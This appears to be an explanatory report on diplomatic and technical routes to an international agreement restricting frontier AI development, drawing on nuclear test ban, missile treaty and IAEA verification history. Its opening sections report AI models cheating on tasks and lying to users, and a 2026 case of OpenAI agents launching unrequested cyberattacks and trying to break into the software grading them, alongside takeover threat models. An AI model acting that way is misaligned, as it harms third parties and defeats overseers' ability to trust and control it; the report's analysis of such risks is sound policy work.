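# Diplomatic and technical routes to an international agreement restricting dangerous AI development

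## What an agreement would be for, and why checking it matters

An international agreement restricting dangerous AI development would commit states, above all the United States and China, to keep the most capable AI systems below an agreed limit or to build them only under agreed conditions. As of early December 2026, no such agreement exists, although researchers have written drafts and the American and Chinese governments have begun to talk. The case for an agreement depends on two disputed claims: that some AI development is dangerous enough to restrict, and that each state could find out whether its rivals were complying.

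### How developers build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work that produces them. A frontier model consists mainly of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights. Engineers set up an automated process, called training, to find these weights rather than choosing them directly. Training feeds the model large amounts of data and adjusts the weights little by little until its outputs improve. The company then runs the model, using the finished weights to answer people's requests. The difference between training and running matters a good deal for what states would give up under an agreement, because a state could forbid new large-scale training and still let hospitals and offices keep using the models they already have.

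Both activities take compute, the computing capacity that specialised AI chips in data centres supply. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision typical of training. At half that rate, 3,000 H100s would need about a month for a training run of this size, and the chips would cost more than $90 million at 2025 prices. Few organisations can assemble that many chips, so many proposals rely on a compute threshold, a quantity of compute above which a rule bans, licenses or monitors an activity.

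Better methods raise capability too. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and a "compute multiplier" that represents all improvements in method. A technique that gets the same result with half the compute has a multiplier of two. Capability could therefore still rise under a cap on FLOP alone, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research that finds new multipliers.

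### How fast the field is moving

Much of the evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR timed hired professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fitted a curve linking a model's chance of success to the human time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

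METR has also looked inside one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. As Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it said the material could speed up other developers. Outsiders must therefore take the finding partly on trust, and states checking on each other would face a much harder version of the same problem.

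Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers' productivity. Suppose that compute and the multiplier each double every year, so their product grows fourfold. At twice the pace, the product would grow sixteenfold. If compute still only doubles, the multiplier has to grow eightfold, which is three doublings a year instead of one. Finding multipliers takes both labour and experiments. If the two count equally and compute for experiments grows no faster, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range was four to nine times, which she raised to about ten because easy discoveries run out. Anthropic staff, asked informally, put their speed-up at about twelve times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's estimate by forecasting that,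 unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather keep them than the best human team.

Sceptics reply that clean test tasks overstate the models' ability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the two companies. At 80% reliability, the projected task lengths were 33 and 41 times too long, and the gap was widening. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. METR itself warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. How capable AI is at ordinary work is therefore quite uncertain, but the rate of change may matter more for diplomats. At METR's rate, the length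 of task that AI can complete would double nearly seven times during a two-year negotiation. At half that rate, it would double more than three times, which is still a tenfold increase.

### What advocates want to prevent

Many advocates of an agreement fear above all that people will lose control of AI systems. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stress that nobody can read a model's goals from its weights or set them by hand. Current models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. The institute wants to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence whose goals diverged from human ones could permanently disempower humanity. The worry extends beyond the fringe. They cite a 2023 survey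 at leading AI conferences in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

An incident in 2026 made the fear more concrete. A large group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to break into the software grading their work. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet. The present danger looks smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of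 catastrophe. The case for an agreement therefore rests mostly on forecasts about later systems.

Even a model that does what its users ask could, if capable enough, help a small group break into critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon. In June 2026 Amodei pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, as proof that the cyber risk was real, and expected that biological risks might soon follow. Amodei (2026) observed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that how much help a model gives depends on the safeguards its developer installs and tests. A single careless developer could therefore undo the precautions that others take.

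The third danger is the race itself. A state that expects a rival's AI to neutralise its nuclear deterrent has a reason to strike first. Developers under pressure to win also have reason to test less and release sooner, even when they share their critics' fears.

This pressure makes advocates doubt that anyone can act alone. A company that stops loses its place to a competitor, and much the same is true of a country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might hold for a couple of years until the next contender arrived. Scher and colleagues therefore want a worldwide halt that could last decades. Amodei wants only to slow progress, which might gain a year or two for safety work. He would start by placing outside evaluators in the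 companies, then seek coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that is possible. A writer for the Toda Peace Institute objected that risks of the size Amodei describes extend beyond the borders of a democratic coalition.

One possible exception is that the United States could control frontier development with domestic law, at least for a while, if it kept a long lead through export controls on chips and very strong protection of its model weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) acknowledges this possibility. A six-month lead would probably be too short.

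### The case against limits

Amodei favours slowing down, but he also believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about medicine, every year of delay would mean deaths that AI could have prevented. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt they propose would forgo benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think the risk of extinction outweighs this. The disagreement is partly about how likely catastrophe is and partly about what researchers would do with the extra time. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

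Limits may also favour the state that cheats. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and shift the balance of power. A government that believes this will not give up a lead in return for a promise alone. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead consists of, how large it has to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. The answers affect how reliable the checking must be. States can tolerate some undetected cheating if a small lead confers little power, but if a small lead could decide a conflict, they will want to catch nearly all cheating, and catch it early.

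Another question is who would control a slowdown. When Amodei called for one in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Moving the decision to governments does not solve the problem. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a council led by the United States and China would control what other countries may build. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, although they expect fewer than on the present course.

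### Rules, verification and response

Verification means the processes and tools one party uses to gain confidence that another is following agreed rules. It is separate from the rules themselves and from the response to a breach. Suppose two states ban training runs above a certain number of FLOP. The ban is the rule, and verification is counting each other's chips and establishing what those chips computed. If one state discovers a forbidden run, it might respond with a protest, sanctions or a return to unrestricted development. Any of these parts can fail while the others work. Negotiators can write a clear rule that nobody can check, and governments can fail to act even when inspectors catch a violation early enough for them to respond.

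Rivals want verification because restraint puts a country at a disadvantage if the others don't practise it. *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) observes that countries may refuse to bind their own companies unless they can see rivals behaving similarly. But verification may also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Access that would let a foreign inspector confirm the size of a training run might also expose the methods behind it, or the military work on neighbouring machines.

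States can check compliance in three broad ways. The first is national technical means, such as satellites and intelligence, which need no cooperation from the state being observed. They may reveal a large building or an unusual demand for electricity, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing. The second is on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors enter a facility under agreed rules and can count chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart thought that inspectors could begin this kind of work immediately if governments let them in. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative noted that a person standing beside a computer learns almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. This limitation has led to interest in a third method, which uses instruments that stay in the facility, on or next to the chips, and report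 on location or use while keeping the underlying data private. Because the monitored state has possession of these instruments, they must withstand tampering by a government with ample money and expertise.

These instruments are mostly unfinished. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the great majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research and development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimated in 2025 that a scalable system for checking sensitive computations might take a few years of intense effort. Scher and Thiergart also held that greater access can often make up for missing technology, which would allow governments to commit first and rely on inspectors while engineers develop the instruments. But governments may refuse to commit until someone shows them that checking works and will not give their secrets away. Scher and colleagues warn that, in the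 meantime, advances in AI and the spread of hardware could make it impossible to build a robust verification regime, meaning the declarations, inspections and instruments behind an agreement. It is therefore an open question whether the political decision to restrict AI development must come before or after the means of checking that rivals have restricted theirs.

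## Nuclear test bans and missile treaties: how the means of detection shaped the terms

*Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) traces the long deadlock between the United States and the Soviet Union to 1946. American negotiators wanted a working control system to check compliance before any political agreement, while Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the bomb first. In 1957 both governments turned to a test ban as a smaller first step. Testing had become unpopular after 1954, when fallout from a 15-megaton American explosion killed a Japanese fisherman, and each side hoped a ban would slow the other's weapons work.

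A nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to hide, because it sends out sound and radio waves and scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. Distant instruments can detect a deep underground explosion only by seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The United States carried out the first fully contained underground test, code-named Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957. When scientists met the following summer to work out how to police a ban, Rainier was still the only such test they could study.

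### The Geneva experts and their network

President Eisenhower proposed the meeting in April 1958, calling technical studies "the necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, answered that a test ban was a political question that experts could not settle, but he then agreed to send experts. Richards and Zavales (1996) note in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the Soviet government saw the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the American government thought they would show whether a treaty was possible. The American delegation consisted of physicists, with three junior State Department observers, whereas the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat.

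When the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, it had one accepted method for telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should first drop. Western scientists would not rely on stations run by the country under suspicion for these readings, because switching a few wires could make a rise register as a fall.

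The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.) William Penney, who led the British delegation, offered a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismographs, which he expected to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan.

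The remaining tenth of events would need a visit from inspectors. Soviet experts expected about 20 such events a year and American experts about 100. The conference left open who would order the visits. Western governments wanted every unexplained event to trigger a visit automatically, whereas the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

Negotiations on a treaty began on 31 October, and the three nuclear powers stopped testing while they talked. In January 1959 the American delegation brought unwelcome data from Hardtack II, a series of tests in Nevada the previous autumn. Explosions seemed to produce weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so perhaps ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes would resemble an explosion of any given size. On these figures, the Geneva network would meet its 90% standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons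 or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China alone would look like five-kiloton explosions.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then worked out a way to cheat on a test ban. A bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity would make the surrounding rock flex without permanently deforming it. He thought this could shrink the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, making a 300-kiloton explosion look like one kiloton. An American panel under Lloyd Berkner put the likely factor nearer ten. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it.

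When the scientists met again in late 1959, they divided by nationality over how to interpret the same measurements. Barth shows how much their disagreement depended on fitting a line to a few points. The American team related an explosion's seismic magnitude M to its yield Y, in kilotons, by M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet team left out the smaller explosions and recalculated some magnitudes, arguing that readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away were unreliable. Its formula was M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. For a one-kiloton explosion, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected magnitude 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Because small earthquakes are much more common than larger ones, this difference of about half a magnitude meant that inspectors would have to pick one explosion out of 25,000 similar earthquakes a year on the American estimate, or out of 3,000 on the final Soviet one.

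Later measurements collected by Richards and Zavales put the seismic magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at about 3.9 in Nevada, which is between the two estimates, and at about 4.45 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which is higher than both. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year could be mistaken for explosions, but the number turned out to be about zero. The American side had been honest about its data but badly wrong about what it could detect, and it took more than ten years to discover the error.

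### Twenty inspections or three

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban tests in the air and sea, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. It wanted inspectors to visit 30% of unidentified seismic events, or about twenty a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold on the condition that it, the United States and Britain also paused smaller tests, but it didn't say how many inspections it would allow. By 1961 it was offering three a year.

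Meanwhile, the pause in testing rested only on promises. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began its largest test series yet, after preparations that had clearly taken some time. The American government had not let its weapons laboratories buy cable, in case the purchase looked like a plan to resume testing. The Geneva talks broke up in January 1962.

Gnome, an American test in a New Mexico salt dome, had shaken confidence further the month before. Seismologists estimated the explosion's depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was actually 350 metres. Under the inspection rules the Soviet Union had proposed, the estimated depth would have counted as proof of an earthquake and ruled out an inspection.

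The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two sides closer. Kennedy came down to eight to ten inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered two or three. They also discussed placing sealed automatic seismographs on each other's soil. The United States thought seven in the Soviet Union might be enough, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. By then American seismologists had found that they had greatly overestimated the number of Soviet earthquakes, and they expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75. Kennedy's figure would have covered more than half of these, and Khrushchev's at most 30%. Neither government had a technical argument for its exact number. Soviet negotiators had said since 1959 that the number should be a political choice, and they regarded every inspection as a chance to spy.

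On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests everywhere except underground, without also insisting on a pause in underground testing. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text between 15 and 25 July. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has five short articles and no inspectors, control posts or monitoring body. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and bans underground tests only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Each state would monitor the others by national technical means, and the ban had been narrowed to cover mainly the places where states could detect a violation from outside.

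Seismology was only part of the reason the treaty allowed underground tests. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and Richards and Zavales doubt that he could have won them for a comprehensive ban, even if the Soviets had agreed on the number of inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the limited treaty on condition that the United States continued an extensive underground test programme. The exception for underground tests, which negotiators could defend on technical grounds, therefore also suited people who wanted to keep testing. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Fallout declined sharply, but over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making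 such tests routine.

### What Project Vela found too late

The Berkner panel had also recommended spending heavily on seismology, and in September 1959 the US Defense Department began the research programme that became Project Vela. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the programme aimed to improve the country's ability to detect and identify foreign nuclear explosions. Before 1960 the US government had spent about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology. The panel proposed about $18 million a year, and Congress provided money on that scale.

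Some of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismographs, most of them outside the United States. Researchers also found that an instrument in a deep borehole picked up signals five to ten times more clearly against the background noise. The first-motion method had proved unreliable, because a weak signal often rises out of the noise with no clear first movement up or down. In the early 1960s seismologists began comparing the waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that spread along its surface. The most important discovery was that an earthquake's surface waves are several times larger than those of an explosion that produces interior waves of the same size.

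With this comparison, and with the depth and location of each event, seismologists could eventually identify almost every event of magnitude 4.5 and above. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s the United States had the monitoring ability it had wanted in 1963, although nobody built the Geneva network. They estimate that the network would have worked down to about magnitude 3 instead of 4, roughly a tenfold improvement. Their calculation benefits from hindsight, and many of the improvements came from practice in monitoring underground tests that a full ban would have stopped. Even so, governments turned down inspections and stations in 1963 partly because of estimates that were much too pessimistic.

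### A threshold that took sixteen years to ratify

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the two sides arrived at that figure. The American arms control agency wanted 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised it to 150 after the defence secretary insisted overnight. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three, so the American weapons programme, not the limits of detection, determined the figure.

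Checking compliance with the treaty meant estimating an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude, and the relationship between the two depends on the rock. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs seismic waves, so an explosion in Kazakhstan registers a higher magnitude than one of the same yield in Nevada. The United States already knew of the problem. In 1965 it had set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the formula used for Nevada gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. But from 1977 its monitoring service applied only about half the correction that the data supported, and from 1981 to 1990 the government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Under the treaty, the two countries were to exchange the test data needed for a better correction once they had ratified it. The Senate did not ratify it, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions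 well enough.

American officials also told Congress that measurement error meant the Soviets could test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply with the 150-kiloton limit. They gave the error as a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in forty of registering at 150 or below. It was just as likely to register above 600, so a cheat could not count on the error working in its favour. Combining three independent kinds of seismic measurement, each uncertain by a factor of two, also reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5.

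The Reagan administration wanted a different instrument, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and they estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. This requires foreigners to work beside a nuclear device, and the Soviet Union had objected that it would help the Americans spy. The Soviets had dropped that objection by December 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

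The result was the Joint Verification Experiment. Specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked out the arrangements with diplomats in Geneva, and in August and September 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure the yield of a nuclear explosion at its test site. At the Nevada explosion, CORRTEX reportedly measured the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS said distant Soviet seismographs had measured 140. Both results were consistent with a legal test, within the methods' margins of error. The White House announced that the experiments had proved CORRTEX effective, the two governments agreed on new verification procedures, and the Senate approved the treaty in September 1990.

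Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute over measurement was largely a pretext. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test because it relies on a cable laid beforehand, and Frank Gaffney, a recently departed Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that government opponents of a full test ban saw this as an advantage. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group that had placed seismic stations around the Soviet test site under a 1986 agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. But Gaffney's account, which came from inside the administration, supports their argument. So does a 1988 finding by Congress's own technology office that well-calibrated seismographs could do about as well as CORRTEX.

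### A working network without a treaty in force

Scientists, meanwhile, kept preparing for a comprehensive ban. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, whose seismologists came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. They worked out how states could pool seismic data, and ran international trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. When diplomats began negotiating a full ban in January 1994, much of the technical groundwork was already done.

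The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. Its seismic network has 170 stations, about as many as Penney proposed in 1958. Fifty send data continuously to an international centre, and 120 supply theirs on request. Other stations detect sound waves in the air and oceans and sample the air for radioactive material. Richards and Zavales put the main seismic network's detection threshold at about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. That corresponds to a yield well below one kiloton on the later formulas for Nevada and Kazakhstan, unless the tester muffles the explosion.

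Yet the treaty is not in force. It takes effect only when all 44 listed states, which had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated, have ratified it. Wikipedia's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists nine that have not: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which signed, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which did not. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), but Tonga is not one of the 44. Until the treaty takes effect, no state can use it to demand an on-site inspection. Late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.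 President Trump accused Russia and China of having already resumed testing, which both deny.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, introduced the most intrusive checks of the Cold War. It abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling because an inspector who finds one banned missile after the deadline has found a violation, without having to count the rest.

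First the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, with the dimensions and weight of each type. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the lists. In the first sixty days, American teams made 114 inspections in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams made 31 in the United States and Western Europe. Together they recorded 7,681 items. One team from each side also measured a randomly chosen missile of each type so that later inspectors could recognize it. Twenty-five years earlier, the Soviet Union had refused to allow more than three inspections a year.

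After this first round, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for five more. General Vladimir Medvedev, who ran the Soviet inspectorate, told a Soviet newspaper that a team landed at an agreed airport and had up to 24 hours to name a site, and that its hosts then had nine hours to get it there. That left little time to hide a missile several metres long. In practice, the treaty also bound other countries. Many of the missiles were on allied soil, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out that those governments had to consent before inspectors could enter.

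Factories posed a harder problem. A plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railway wagons, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. Soviet negotiators proposed that Americans live outside the gates and examine what came out, and the treaty gave up to 30 inspectors the right to do so around the clock for as long as 13 years. The inspectors could not enter the factory. They weighed and measured each wagon large enough to hold a missile, and used an imaging machine to check the length and diameter of the missile inside. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history, explains that these random openings were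 meant to deter anyone from hiding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. Soviet inspectors kept the same watch on a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah.

Apart from the imaging machine, inspectors mostly used scales and tape measures. Much of their work would have been possible in 1963 if leaders in Moscow had been as willing to let foreigners in as they were now. By May 1991 inspectors had watched the destruction of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

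The inspection rights expired in 2001, although the ban had no end date. From 2013 the United States raised concerns with Russia about a new cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, and eventually said that Russia had deployed several battalions of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that Russia repeatedly denied any violation. American intelligence found the missile, but Russia did not return to compliance, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

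### Counting warheads

The 1991 START treaty capped long-range weapons, which both countries meant to keep. Enforcing a cap required counting warheads, but a missile can carry several under its nose cone, where satellites cannot see them. START therefore assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and counted the missiles. This gave an upper limit on how many warheads each country could deploy, though not necessarily the actual number. The treaty also required both sides to share most of the data their missiles transmitted in test flights. It took effect in 1994 and expired in December 2009.

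New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and for the first time counted the actual warheads on each missile. They exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. Inspectors from the other country then arrived at a base on short notice, chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads, as long as inspectors could still count them. The covers were a simple answer to the transparency-security trade-off, because inspectors learned the number of warheads but nothing about their design.

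Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it. By February 2018, the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports disarmament, had counted 252 inspections and more than 14,700 notifications.

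The limits still did not fully cover weapons that were difficult to count. A heavy bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons, but neither country normally keeps them on board, so an inspector would find nothing to count. The treaty therefore counted each bomber as carrying one warhead. It set no limit on warheads in storage.

The United States and Russia agreed to stop inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to restart them in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine. It promised to respect the limits but stopped exchanging data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* reports that the United States detected no Russian breakout from the main limits, but could no longer confirm the number of warheads. American officials thought Russia might have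 slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. A few visits to missile bases could have helped settle such a small discrepancy, and they lacked only Russia's consent, since the methods and trained inspectors still existed.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time in decades, no treaty limits American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Washington wants any successor treaty to include China. The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that no negotiations on a new treaty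 had begun. China has never accepted a limit on its strategic nuclear arms, so it has never opened its missile bases to the kind of counting that Washington and Moscow allowed each other for decades.

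## Nuclear safeguards, biological and chemical weapons, and the ozone layer

The treaties on testing and missiles covered weapons that only governments built. AI companies sell their models to the public, and the same chips can train a dangerous model one month and serve hospitals the next. Treaties on technologies that industry also uses may be closer precedents. These cover nuclear energy, biology, chemicals, and the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. States had very different means of checking each other's compliance when they signed these four agreements.

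### Accounting for nuclear material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised help with civilian nuclear energy, which they have largely given, and negotiations on disarmament, which have made little progress. The civilian help makes verification necessary, because the same industry can supply both reactors and bombs. An enrichment plant raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It can stop at the few per cent that most power reactors need, or continue to the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer. Reactors also produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract from the spent fuel.

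The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, published its first rules for safeguards, or checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, in 1961. Its inspectors were already at work when states signed the NPT in 1968, but the treaty left the details of safeguards to later agreements between the agency and each state. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how a committee of the IAEA's board drew up standard terms for these agreements after the treaty took effect. Under these terms, each state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material, and the agency checks the declaration with inspections, measurements, seals and cameras.

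The basic method is bookkeeping. For each area of a plant, the operator takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with a physical count at the end:

material unaccounted for = starting stock + receipts − shipments − final stock

The answer is rarely zero, because measurements have errors and material sticks in pipes. The agency therefore compares the gap with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

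How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The aim is to detect a diversion within roughly that time. An advisory group proposed the first numerical goals in 1977, nine years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not requirements.

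Diversion is harder to detect at large plants because the measurement error is larger. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The error could be as much as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An operator could divert small amounts that stay within that error, or borrow material from another plant on the day of the count to hide a shortfall. Seals, cameras and more frequent counts make this harder, but only where the agency knows there is material to monitor.

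### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and the IAEA inspected its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the inspected areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about the rest, but the IAEA had no hard information. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything and told the IAEA to inspect without delay.

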